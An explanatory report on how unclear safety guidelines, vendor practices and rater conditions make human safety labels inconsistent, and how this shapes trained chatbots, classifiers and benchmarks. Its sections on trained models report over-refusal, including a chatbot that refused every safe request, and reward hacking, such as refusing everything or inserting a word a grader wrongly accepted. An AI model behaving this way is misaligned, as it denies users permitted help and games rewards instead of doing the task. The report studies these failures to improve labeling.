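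Anthropic said a vendor had created the spreadsheet "without our involvement". It said it had not known about the document until that day and could not validate its contents. Surge declined to comment on that point, but said it restricts documents by project and access level where possible and was looking into the matter.

A list of permitted sources can change a harm label, even though it isn't a harm policy. For example, a user might ask whether a herbal supplement is safe to take with a prescription drug, and the chatbot might say yes. A rater who checks the Mayo Clinic's website, which was on the permitted list, may find a warning and mark the reply as harmful. A rater at a vendor without such a list may find a Reddit thread in which several people took both without trouble, and mark the reply as safe. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, it didn't know the list existed, so it could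 not have given it to its other vendors. The spreadsheet doesn't show how closely Surge's workers followed the list.

*Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) summarizes a June 2025 *Business Insider* investigation, which found that Scale AI managed projects for Meta, Google and xAI through Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The reporters reviewed 85 documents containing thousands of pages. These included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google, which described weaknesses of its chatbot Bard and how contractors should address them.

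Some of the files were also editable. If a supervisor added a sentence to a shared guideline to help one team, the rule would change for everyone who opened the file later, while a team with its own copy would keep the old text. Google Docs stores earlier versions, so Scale could probably have traced such an edit, but labels aren't normally stored with the version of the guideline the rater read. Ticong doesn't report that anyone changed a rating rule this way.

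Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from the systems it manages. None of the three clients commented. Restricting access protects confidential material but also makes it harder for outsiders to compare what different vendors tell their raters.

### What raters say about their instructions

Raters can describe how much guidance reached them, though outsiders usually can't check their accounts against company records. In the *Guardian* report that Casilli reproduces, a GlobalLogic rater said raters typically received as little information as possible. "We had no idea where it was going," she said of the work. Another rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, and in that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Rachael Sawyer had ten minutes per task.

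Rebecca Jackson-Artis began rating after less than a week of training. She said that supervisors told her to put quality before speed, then criticized her within days for working too slowly. Google replied that its suppliers employ the raters, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. In an earlier article, *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a contractor described colleagues as stressed, underpaid and unaware of "what's going on".

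Time limits could make two vendors' labels differ even if their guidelines were identical. A rater with ten minutes instead of 30 has to work mostly from memory rather than look up exceptions, and "refuse advice on crime" is easier to remember than the exemption for prevention. Vendors can also tell their raters about changes at different times. According to Android Authority, GlobalLogic told its raters about Google's rule against skipping specialized prompts. If another vendor had done so a month later, its raters would have spent that month skipping medical prompts that GlobalLogic's raters were already labeling.

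AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They asked whether employers clearly stated the metrics that workers had to meet to remain in good standing. Half found the metrics somewhat unclear, 36% very unclear, and 14% completely clear. The question was about keeping a job, so the answers don't measure ambiguity in safety guidelines. But raters who don't know how their employer scores them may guess what reviewers want instead of working out what the policy says.

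One respondent, a GlobalLogic worker in Texas, had to reach 97% accuracy using Google Docs that did not cover the range of responses raters saw each day. Another, a fact-checker in Florida, described three or four revisions of the instructions in quick succession and guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of unusable work. Of the workers given an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to finish accurately. More than 60% skipped or escalated tasks for this reason at least occasionally. If they skip the long, complicated tasks, a vendor with tight time limits will supply fewer labels on difficult cases.

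The survey can't show which vendors give better instructions. Its respondents worked for 28 vendors, an average of fewer than six respondents per vendor, and did many kinds of work besides safety rating. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found them through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints.

### How scoring can pull teams apart

Vendors check raters by having a reviewer look at finished work or by giving raters test items with gold labels, sometimes hidden among ordinary tasks. At Sama, senior "quality analysts" checked junior labelers' work, and accuracy affected pay. A worker at Telus, another vendor, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company rates workers weekly on quality-control tasks. Either method can catch careless work, but raters also learn the vendor's reading of the policy from it, whether or not the developer shares that reading.

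Suppose two vendors label the same mix of requests. The guideline is clear on 90% of them, and raters at both vendors label those correctly 95% of the time. The other 10% resemble the shopkeeper's question, and at first each vendor's raters split evenly on them. Vendor A then scores its raters against gold labels of "answer" for these requests, while Vendor B uses gold labels of "refuse." Eventually raters match their own vendor's gold labels 95% of the time.

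| Average agreement between | Before scoring | After scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters at the same vendor | 86.5% | 90.5% |
| One rater from each vendor | 86.5% | 82.4% |

Each vendor can report that agreement rose by four percentage points, while the developer's combined data has become less consistent. On the disputed requests, raters from different vendors now agree only 9.5% of the time. Neither vendor can detect this disagreement from its own figures, but the developer could if it sent some of the same items to both.

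Removing raters has the same effect as retraining them. Scale marked individual contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating" in spreadsheets that were exposed. Ticong doesn't give the criteria, but if agreement with reviewers was one of them, a contractor who understood the client's policy better than the reviewer did could have been marked "low quality" or "cheating".

An appeal could reveal a reviewer's mistake, but some managers discourage appeals. A former worker at Outlier, a platform for AI training work, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without relevant expertise had marked down a response in the worker's own field. The worker said managers often didn't examine such appeals properly and instead advised people to raise their average by completing more good tasks. The disputed rule then stays unchanged, and the developer never learns that someone questioned it.

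GlobalLogic's raters also hold "consensus meetings" when two of them rate the same case differently. One rater told the *Guardian* that in practice the more domineering person "bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, said people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation can sway a group's decision. Such meetings can improve accuracy, but they mean the two ratings are no longer independent. If the vendor calculates agreement from the final labels, agreement will look high even when the guideline is unclear, and other pairs of raters may settle the same question the other way.

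### The closest measurements

To isolate a vendor's effect, researchers would give two vendors the same items, the same written guideline and comparable raters, then let each vendor train and review its team as usual. They could then compare disagreement between the vendors with disagreement within each vendor.

Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, came closest to this design. They recruited 96 raters from two unnamed rating platforms, and had 40 people judge each of 990 chatbot conversations. All of them used the same form, with 24 safety questions. The researchers recorded each person's answers on a conversation as 72 zeros and ones, three for each question, and measured the distance between two raters. If that distance is the share of the 72 entries that differ, then disagreeing on one question adds 2/72, or about 0.028.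 On that reading, two raters from the same pool disagreed on this many of the 24 questions per conversation:

| Raters | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| In the United States | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| In India | 1.6 | 2.9 |

Raters in Pool 2 disagreed with one another about twice as much as those in Pool 1. The gap appears in both countries, so a different mix of nationalities doesn't explain it. But these figures only measure consistency within each pool, so they don't show that the pools had different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. When the researchers compared distances within and across the pools, they found no statistically significant differences, although their abstract mentions significant differences between platforms.

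Pool 2 had only 24 raters, so the study could have missed a real difference. Its raters were also more experienced, as 14 of the 24 had taken part in a round four months earlier, compared with five of the 72 in Pool 1. Of these 19 raters, 11 contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Some of the disagreement between any two vendors would therefore appear even if the same people did the work twice. Above all, the paper doesn't describe separate training or reviewing on each platform, which is how a vendor would normally pass on its own reading of a policy.

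The difference is larger between ordinary raters and specialists. In *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues compared more than 100 crowd raters with trust and safety experts on the 350 conversations in DICES-350. The experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them, usually because only the experts labeled the conversation unsafe. Random mistakes would probably be split more evenly, so the two groups seem to have applied different standards. The paper links the disagreements to the structure and content of the conversations and to raters' reasons, and argues against assuming the expert labels are correct.

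Google's experts and the crowd differed in training and knowledge of the policy as well as in where they worked, so this comparison doesn't isolate a vendor effect. Voting may also account for part of the gap, because the crowd's label was a majority vote, which can hide a large minority who answered "unsafe".

Professional raters and researchers agreed much more closely in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), a study of online comments. Two researchers used the public text of the policies to relabel 500 comments that professionals had already judged, and a third helped settle their disagreements. The researchers disputed at most 2% of the comments that the professionals had marked as violations, and 8% of those that the professionals had allowed. Only the professionals could see the surrounding conversation, so some of that 8% may have been acceptable in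 context. The researchers weren't trained policy raters and may also have misapplied the policies.

*Paved with True Intents* relabeled prompts from WildGuardMix, so its labels can be roughly compared with the originals. The new annotators had a kappa of 0.55 with one another. Their agreement with the original labels corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 if harmful and safe labels were equally common. They seem to have agreed more with each other than with the earlier labels, which is what one would expect if the two teams had read a policy differently. But the new annotators also had a different task, because they had to write down what they thought the user wanted as well as rate harm. The researchers also chose prompts that were difficult for a classifier trained on other WildGuardMix labels, so the figures exaggerate the disagreement to expect on ordinary requests.

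For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues compared the contractors who produced training data with a held-out group who produced none. Contractors in the training group agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and those in the held-out group 77.3%. These figures measure agreement within each group, so the two groups could still have disagreed with each other on some items. They did rank the models similarly, so their overall preferences were probably close.

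OpenAI also divided its contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of contractors in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. This small drop suggests that changing individual raters has little effect. It is weak evidence about changing vendors, because Ouyang and colleagues don't report dividing the contractors by vendor, so each group could have included people from both Upwork and Scale AI. The separate held-out group came from the same vendors as the training group but had not taken the screening test, so comparing those two groups mainly shows the effect of using different, unscreened people.

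*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* estimates that 3,000 to 6,000 labels in the BeaverTails safety dataset could change if different people relabeled it. The researchers extrapolated this range from disagreements between model graders, not human raters.

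## What do inconsistent labels do to the trained model?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it acknowledged that the model could still misbehave after training on human feedback, and that this could happen where OpenAI had underspecified its instructions to labelers. The model might give advice on committing crimes or refuse an innocuous request. When a user asked an early version where to find cheap cigarettes, it declined to explain how to get "illegal or harmful products". OpenAI responded in part by rewriting some conflicting comparisons in the reward model's training data. It did not say which instructions were unclear or how much of the misbehavior they explained.

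### A model that refused every safe request

A year later, Mu and colleagues described one such failure in enough detail to trace it from the guideline to the chatbot. Their raters received a mixture of safe and unsafe requests, sampled four responses to each from a model, and scored them from 1 to 7. The guideline called for diverse responses, but at first it did not specify how many of the safe requests should have a refusal among the four.

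A rater could therefore follow the guideline on a safe request by collecting one good answer, one incomplete answer, one rude answer and one wrong answer. All four scores could be correct, but the reward model would not learn from them that refusing this request is a mistake. The raters also sampled from a model trained only to be helpful, which probably rarely refused a safe request unless they prompted it to.

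The training prompts included 2,679 safe requests that the chatbot should answer and 2,679 unsafe ones that it should firmly refuse. Refusals earned the top scores on unsafe requests, but only a third of the safe requests had a badly rated refusal. If each unsafe request had one good refusal, the data contained 2,679 good refusals and about 893 bad ones, which matches the three-to-one imbalance that Mu and colleagues report.

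The chatbot trained on this data refused every safe request in the test set. It also got a perfect safety score, since a chatbot that refuses everything never produces disallowed content. Safety comparisons made up 1% of the reward model's comparisons. The other 99% contained no requests for potentially unsafe content, so the reward model had almost nothing else from which to learn when to refuse.

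Mu and colleagues then compared the reward model's average scores on safe requests and found that it gave refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. So a chatbot that refused everything would lose very little reward on safe requests and still get full reward on unsafe ones. The researchers say this makes it easier to "reward hack", which means earning a high score without doing what the developer wants.

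The problem came from the mix of examples, and the researchers discovered it only after they had finished training the chatbot. It could have happened even if every label had been correct and two raters had agreed on every score, giving a perfect kappa.

They repaired the data by replacing one less-than-ideal response to each safe request with a refusal from a handwritten list of about 50. They then trained a second model, which didn't refuse everything. The repair took fairly little work because refusing a safe request is wrong however politely the refusal is worded. Stock examples can't fix most gaps in a guideline.

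### The over-refusal that remained

Researchers on the team then compared the repaired model with two others, without knowing which model had written which response. One of these was trained without safety data, and the other with rule-based rewards, in which a language model checks each response against specific written rules. They judged that 283 of the prompts should be answered and 70 firmly refused.

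| Training | Safe requests answered | Responses free of disallowed content |
|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| Human safety data, after the repair | 84.7% | 100% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.0% | 97.3% |

Training on human safety data eliminated disallowed content in this test, but refusals of safe requests rose from about 2% to 15%. Real users may see a higher refusal rate than this average. The test included 198 prompts from XSTest, a public set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. In a separate automatic check, the model trained on human data answered 95.5% of these prompts. If the evaluators considered them all safe, the model must have refused about 40% of the remaining safe requests, which came from real conversations.

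Vague wording can't explain all of this over-refusal. The raters knew the content and behavior policies, had labeled similar prompts for several months, and had detailed guidelines on scoring. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of their labels, because the rule-based model also learned from different ideal responses, written by a language model.

A chatbot can also over-refuse when every label is correct. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it more likely to refuse requests that it processes in a similar way. Harmless requests that sound dangerous are especially similar. After safety training, two models resisted more than 90% of harmful requests, but their refusal rate for harmless requests that sounded dangerous rose above 20%. The probability of refusal rose early in training, even for an ordinary prompt.

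Such spillover would affect the shopkeeper who asks about shoplifting methods, because the question shares most of its words with a thief's. A clear guideline would give the developer correct labels for both questions, but the developer would still need enough examples like the shopkeeper's to counteract the refusals the model learns from examples like the thief's.

### Random errors and shared misreadings

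When labeling errors are in the same direction, they change which requests a model refuses. Otherwise, they mostly weaken what it learns.

Suppose a share p of careful raters would prefer the answer to the refusal, and a share ε of all labels then gets swapped at random, through slips of attention. The share of labels that favor the answer becomes

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

and a little rearranging gives

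p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

Swapping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the majority's lead by 1 − 2ε. If ε is below one half, the majority stays on the same side, and collecting more labels makes it easier to detect.

When raters misread a rule in the same way, their labels shift in the same direction, and collecting more labels does not remove the shift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a simple formula for this kind of shift. Suppose raters would normally prefer an answer with probability p. If a share f of the labels comes from affected raters, and their probability of preferring the answer changes by δ, the overall share of labels in its favor becomes p + fδ. The paper's hypothesis, which it presents as still to be tested, is that distressing work changes raters' preferences, but the formula applies equally to a team that misreads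 a rule.

Suppose a fifth of the labels come from raters whose vendor taught them to refuse any request that mentions a crime. The table compares them with random swaps of a fifth of all labels:

| Labels | Borderline request: share favoring the answer and learned gap | Clearly innocent request: share favoring the answer and learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 60%, 0.41 toward answering | 95%, 2.94 toward answering |
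| 20% swapped at random | 56%, 0.24 toward answering | 77%, 1.21 toward answering |
| 20% from raters who always prefer the refusal | 48%, 0.08 toward refusing | 76%, 1.15 toward answering |

On the borderline request, the misreading changes only 12% of the labels, because 40% of the affected raters would have preferred the refusal anyway. The random swaps change more labels, but only the misreading reverses the preference. On the clearly innocent request, the two kinds of error have about the same effect. More generally, this misreading reverses the label majority on every request for which between 50% and 62.5% of careful raters would prefer the answer, so the refusal boundary moves across requests that were already difficult.

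Hiring more people from the same vendor does little to help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if raters work in groups of 200 and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. They chose 0.1 for illustration because nobody has measured the correlation for this kind of work.

Some raters preferred replies with a US suicide hotline number. That may be a shared error of this kind, since raters who live in the same country are likely to share the preference. A reward model can learn from their rankings that the number improves a reply, and the chatbot may then give it to someone in distress in Poland. Mu and colleagues don't report how many raters had this preference or whether the chatbot learned to include the number.

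### Experiments with altered labels

Most experiments on label errors test random errors. In the standard procedure, described in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers pick a fixed share of comparisons at random and swap the preferred and rejected responses. The results therefore provide little evidence about the effects of guidelines that many raters misread in the same way.

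Reward models tolerate random errors fairly well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some training labels with arbitrary ones and measured how often the reward model picked the better response in a standard test. Accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced and 75.7% with half replaced. On the safety questions, it fell only from 88.5% to 87.8%. Those questions probably include many clear cases, where a weakened signal is still strong enough. One systematic error, shifting labels consistently along the rating scale, also did almost no harm, perhaps because it changed how strong the preferences looked more than which response won.

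Inconsistent labels can harm a chatbot more than one would expect from the reward model's accuracy. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trained a reward model on data with 30% of the labels swapped at random, then used it to train a chatbot. That chatbot won 48.7% of comparisons, while one whose reward model had clean labels won 74.3%. The first chatbot's quality also fell later in training as it moved further from its starting point. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) cites an earlier finding that a 10% increase in swapped labels can cut a chatbot's win rate by 30%.

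A likely explanation is that a reward model can memorize some of the wrong labels, which turns random errors into fixed errors in the reward that the chatbot can learn to exploit. Real labeling errors are also unevenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, are noisy, and notes that disagreement is greater on complex or ambiguous prompts. In a safety dataset, those are the prompts near the refusal boundary.

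In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) ran the clearest test of a shared bias. They signed every response with a first name associated with women or men and with Black or white people. They then simulated 60 raters, most of whom tended to favor certain names, and trained a chatbot on the raters' choices. They used direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

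This training raised the probability that the smaller of the two main models would sign with a woman's name from about 50% to 96%. For names associated with Black people, the probability rose from 52% to 99%, although a third of the raters leaned the other way. When two responses differed only in that respect, the favored name won about 67% of the votes, so training turned a two-to-one preference among the raters into a nearly universal pattern in the model's responses.

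Ferrara and colleagues also prove two results that apply to misread guidelines. First, the chatbot is trained without information about who cast each vote, so it can reproduce only what the raters have in common, not how individuals differ from the group. Second, the votes can't show whether a shared preference is a bias. If every rater favors refusals by the same amount, the labels look exactly as they would if refusals really were better by that amount. A developer needs outside information to tell the two apart, such as judgments from people known to apply the policy correctly.

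The raters' votes in that experiment were simulated, and a signature is easier for a model to copy than a rule about crime. With real raters from MultiPref, who tended to prefer longer answers, the same training lengthened the smaller model's answers from 289 tokens (words or parts of words) to 385. Those raters favored formatted text about as strongly as longer answers, yet training hardly changed how often the chatbot used formatting. A developer therefore can't use the strength of a bias in the labels alone to predict how much the chatbot's behavior will change.

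Research on automatic graders for mathematics and code offers an analogy. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate. In one study, researchers reversed the grades on 40% of the questions, and a model still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% under correct grading. In another, the grader wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python", and the success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model could include that word in any response, just as a chatbot can refuse any request. Human preferences are less clear-cut than mathematical answers, but the chatbot that always refuses fits the same pattern.

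### Reward models on disputed pairs

If raters split evenly over whether to refuse, a reward model should ideally give the refusal and the compliant response nearly equal scores. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and compared the score gaps on 500 held-out examples. The gaps were about as large on disputed pairs as on pairs where the raters agreed.

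They also tested whether a small gap signals that raters disagree. A score of 1 means the gaps identify strongly disputed pairs perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their standard reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two much larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref.

This is partly because developers often train on the majority vote, which hides disagreement among annotators. But training on every individual vote did not improve the result. On MultiPref, it lowered the model's average confidence on agreed pairs from 79% to 67% without helping it pick out the disputed ones. On a new pair, the reward model has to rely on general features, such as length or tone, which may predict which response most people prefer but not how many would disagree.

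Zhang and colleagues got somewhat better results by training a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. It scored 0.62 on MultiPref, which is still far from reliable, and picked the preferred response as well as the standard model did. Most of the disputes in these datasets are about style, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would find disputed refusals.

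The reward may therefore push the chatbot firmly toward either answering the shopkeeper or refusing, even when the rule is disputed. The direction depends on which features the question shares with other examples.

### Safety classifiers

Inconsistent labels affect classifiers more directly, because a classifier is trained to reproduce the labels. The Qwen3Guard Technical Report (Qwen, 2025), on Alibaba's safety classifier, found that the mix of labels alone can move the boundary between safe and unsafe. It compares a classifier trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples with one trained on twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones. The second was more permissive and labeled some borderline items safe that the first had labeled unsafe.

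The Qwen team used this effect to find borderline examples. It trained pairs of classifiers on different mixtures of training data, used them to label data they had not seen, and marked the items that the two classifiers in a pair labeled differently as "controversial". A company that uses the finished classifier can choose to treat controversial items as safe or unsafe.

Developers who combine datasets also combine the guidelines used to label them. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merged parts of nine safety datasets whose harm categories didn't match. The researchers found that translating the old labels into one set of categories introduced errors, so they relabeled everything. They used three language models and sent conversations to human annotators when the models disagreed on the safety label or the category. *Protect* (2025), a paper on safety filters for businesses,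 reports that a language model changed about 21% of the original labels in its training data, mostly from violation to non-violation. If the language model was right, a filter trained on the original labels would have learned to block too much.

### Benchmarks

The same inconsistencies distort the tests that developers use to compare models. Qwen tested its largest Qwen3Guard classifier on seven English benchmarks of user requests, once with controversial items counted as unsafe and once with them counted as safe. The scores are F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are really unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags:

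| Benchmark | Controversial counted as unsafe | Controversial counted as safe |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average of all seven | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Both columns show the same classifier, but its score changes by 12 to 15 points between them on the first three benchmarks, and not always in the same direction. ToxicChat's labels fit a lenient policy and Aegis's labels fit a strict one, so no single setting can do well on both.

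Qwen reports an average of 90.0, using the better setting for each benchmark. With either setting fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a competitor, PolyGuard. Qwen's classifier therefore ranks higher only if a developer may choose the setting separately for each benchmark.

Random errors in test labels tend to hide differences between models. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for models that handle images as well as text, uses the same factor as above, 1 − 2ε. If a share ε of the labels is swapped at random, the measured effect is multiplied by this factor on average. Errors that depend on a model's score could instead make the measured effect larger. When the training and test labels share a misreading of the policy, the wrong model can also score higher. For example, if one vendor labels both sets and treats every mention of crime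 as unsafe, a classifier that copies this mistake will outscore one that applies the developer's policy.

Many benchmarks replace human labels with a language model's judgments, but this doesn't avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues had a language model choose between pairs of responses. In MultiPref, it picked a winner in 74% of the pairs people disagreed on, about as often as in pairs where they agreed. When people disagreed over whether a chatbot should refuse, the model chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal only 18%.

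The researchers then examined the 50 prompts that one of their reward models rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. For 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying response every time. A developer whose policy is to refuse in such cases would lose points for following it.

In disputed pairs where both responses refused, a plain statement of inability lost 71% of the time, while refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help usually won. The example policy from Mu and colleagues requires that plain statement when a user asks for criminal advice, so a chatbot that followed the policy could score worse than one that ignored it.

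## Can clearer rules or model graders remove the inconsistency?

Clearer rules can remove much of the inconsistency, as the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues showed. But a guideline often works less well for other teams than for the one that wrote it. A model grader still has to interpret whatever its policy leaves open. When three leading models of 2025 judged the same responses against OpenAI's Model Spec, each pair agreed only 68% to 77% of the time.

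### Piloting and revising a guideline

Teams usually find the gaps in a guideline by having several raters independently label the same small sample. They work out why the raters disagreed on some items, change the wording or add an example, and test the new version on fresh items, because reusing the old ones would partly test whether raters remember the discussion.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend asking whether each dispute was caused by the task's design, whether the labeling scheme is mistaken or ambiguous, and whether more clarification would help. Some labels depend on the rater's own judgment no matter how the instructions are written.

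In *Hate Towards the Political Opponent* (2021), a study of tweets about the 2020 US election, two annotators refined the labeling guidelines over a few rounds, labeling 100 new tweets in each. After the first round, they discussed why they had disagreed so much about which tweets were hateful or offensive, then described that category in more detail and added examples. When the guidelines were finished, one of them and a new annotator labeled another 100 tweets.

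| Round | Annotators | Kappa for hateful or offensive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original pair | −0.02 |
| 2 | Original pair | 0.42 |
| 3 | Original pair | 0.73 |
| Final check | One of the pair and a newcomer | 0.62 |

In the first round, the two annotators agreed no better than chance on offensive speech, but their kappas were above 0.8 on whether a tweet favored Trump or Biden. They were evidently reading the tweets carefully, so their disagreement came from the rule for labeling offensive speech.

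The newcomer's score matters most for a large project, because most of its raters will have missed the discussions. The drop from 0.73 to 0.62 suggests the original pair had settled some questions by talking and never wrote down the answers. The drop could also be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is at least 0.10 with 100 tweets in each round.

*Revisiting Hate Speech Benchmarks* (2023) reports a similar drop. Two researchers and a lexicographer refined their guidelines until they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80. A professional annotation company then labeled the whole dataset. On 100 tweets per batch that the first group had also labeled, agreement averaged 0.71. A developer that pilots a guideline with its own staff should therefore expect less agreement from its vendors.

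Neither project kept a comparison group on the old guidelines, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned raters to the different instructions, so their experiment is better evidence that the instructions themselves matter.

### One vague rule, before and after

Suppose a guideline contains the sentence "The model should refuse requests for advice on crime." In a pilot, raters split over the shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A revised rule might read as follows:

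| Revised rule | Dispute it settles |
|---|---|
| Judge the user's request, not the model's reply. | Whether a safe reply makes a dangerous request acceptable |
| Mark "refuse" if the user wants help committing a crime. Mark "answer" if the user wants to prevent or detect one. | Whether "advice on crime" includes crime prevention |
| Accept the purpose the user gives unless something else in the conversation contradicts it. | Whether to believe that the user owns a shop |
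| Example: "Which shoplifting tricks should my staff watch for?" Answer. | How the rule applies to a shopkeeper |
| Example: "How do I get a coat past the alarm?" Refuse. | How the rule applies when the user plans to steal |
| If no sentence here settles the label, mark "unclear" and explain why. | What to do with everything else |

The third row is both a clarification and a policy decision, because a thief who lies will get an answer. The developer has to decide whether that is acceptable before anyone can write that sentence of the guidelines.

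Testing the new rule on fresh items would show what it still misses. A landlord who asks how burglars choose apartments fits the second row. A novelist who asks how a character would steal a coat wants neither to commit a crime nor to prevent one, so careful raters should mark the request "unclear". The next version of the rule could add a sentence about fiction.

*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) describes a revision of this kind for a dataset of German hate speech. In the first round, annotators wrote 2,209 examples meant to fool a classifier, and an expert had to resolve 208 disagreements. One problem was deciding which groups the rule protected, so the researchers specified that migrant groups count only if they have a history of marginalization or discrimination in German-speaking countries. Annotators still need to know that history to apply the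 rule, so a list of groups would have left them less to decide.

The researchers also corrected the old labels. An expert recorded which group each first-round example targeted, then adjusted the labels group by group. Because the target is recorded separately from the label, the team could later change how it labels examples about a group without rereading every example.

### When more detail doesn't help

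More detailed guidelines don't always increase agreement. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) mentions a team that found that more annotators agreed on whether comments were toxic when the guideline was more generic. This may be because a broad category requires fewer fine distinctions. Two annotators can agree that a comment is toxic and still disagree over whether it is a threat or an insult.

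Detailed rules can also lead coders to agree on the wrong labels. Kraus and Kroll describe an earlier UCLA project that sorted television programs by their violence. Its researchers focused on getting coders to agree, and they succeeded. But the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would do. Kraus and Kroll conclude that overly rigid rules can interfere with the everyday understanding people bring to a task.

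A researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues worked with a team labeling gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, where lawyers and witnesses constantly interrupt each other. Labeling longer passages improved agreement, but a claim repeated five times in one passage then counted only once, although repetition may affect a jury. A chatbot developer could lose information in the same way by having raters label whole conversations instead of single replies. Raters would no longer disagree about where the harm began, but the labels wouldn't show which reply caused it.

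Long guidelines also take time to use. Röttger and colleagues note that raters need training and enough time on each item to look things up, and mention the 300-page guidelines that Facebook's moderators used in 2021. The people Harvey and colleagues interviewed struggled to cover every case while keeping the text readable.

These are reasons to test each addition on raters who work under normal time limits. They don't show that longer guidelines generally lower accuracy, because the UCLA example is an anecdote and the survey's finding is about agreement, not whether the labels were correct.

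### Escalation, rulings and version tags

Some requests will fit no rule, however many times a team revises its guidelines. Raters can guess at the label, or they can escalate the request to someone who decides for everyone. They could escalate whenever they can't point to the sentence in the guidelines that settles the label, which is a clearer threshold than Project Lily's "potential safety concerns."

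Suppose two raters label the same 10,000 requests, and the guideline doesn't settle 1,000 of them. If the raters guess independently on those and are equally likely to choose either label, they will disagree on about 500. If both instead recognize the same 600 as unclear and send them to one arbitrator, they will guess on the other 400 and disagree on about 200. Escalation misses cases in which a rater is confident but wrong, so the developer still needs two people to label some of the same items to find them.

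The arbitrator's 600 decisions are expensive, but many will answer the same question. If the arbitrator writes each answer in a log that every rater can search, later raters can look up the ruling. All vendors need to use the same log, or each will build up its own interpretation. An entry could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | A user says they write crime novels and asks how a character would shoplift. Should the model answer? |
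| Ruling | Yes, in general terms |
| Reason | The user states a lawful purpose, and the story doesn't need step-by-step instructions |
| In force from | Guideline version 2.3 |
| Earlier labels to check | Requests about crime that mention a story, novel or film |
| Next revision | Add the case to the guideline as an example |

The last field matters because the log can become a second guideline, longer and less organized than the first. Moving common rulings into the main text keeps the log short.

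Each label also needs a tag showing which version of the guideline the rater used and the number of any ruling the rater applied. A date doesn't reliably identify the version when teams receive a change at different times, as may have happened with Google's rule on repeated slurs. With tags, the developer can find the labels made under an old rule and calculate agreement separately for each version.

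The tag shows which text a rater had, but not whether the rater read it or received different advice in a chat channel. The arbitrator can also be wrong, and a shared log will spread the mistake to every team. Recording the reason for each ruling is therefore worthwhile, because a rater who sees a bad reason can challenge it. The case for logs and tags rests mostly on reasoning like this, not on experiments that measure their effect.

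### Splitting the judgment into yes/no statements

Another way to make a judgment more consistent is to break it into smaller questions. Mu and colleagues developed rule-based rewards because they found that language models were better at specific questions, such as whether a reply contains an apology, than at scoring a reply against a long policy. The method turns the policy into a reward in four steps:

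1. Researchers write propositions, which are statements about a response that are either true or false. One is that the response "contains a short apology". Others are that it refuses, that it is judgmental, or that it complies with at least part of the request.
2. A language model reads each response and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Its prompt contains the relevant policy and some examples, and asks for a yes or no. The probabilities it gives those two words supply the estimate.
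3. Rules combine the propositions into five classes, from ideal to disallowed. A reply that refuses without judgmental language may be ideal for a request that calls for a refusal and unacceptable for one that the model should answer.
4. A formula gives each proposition and class a weight and adds the result to the ordinary reward model's score.

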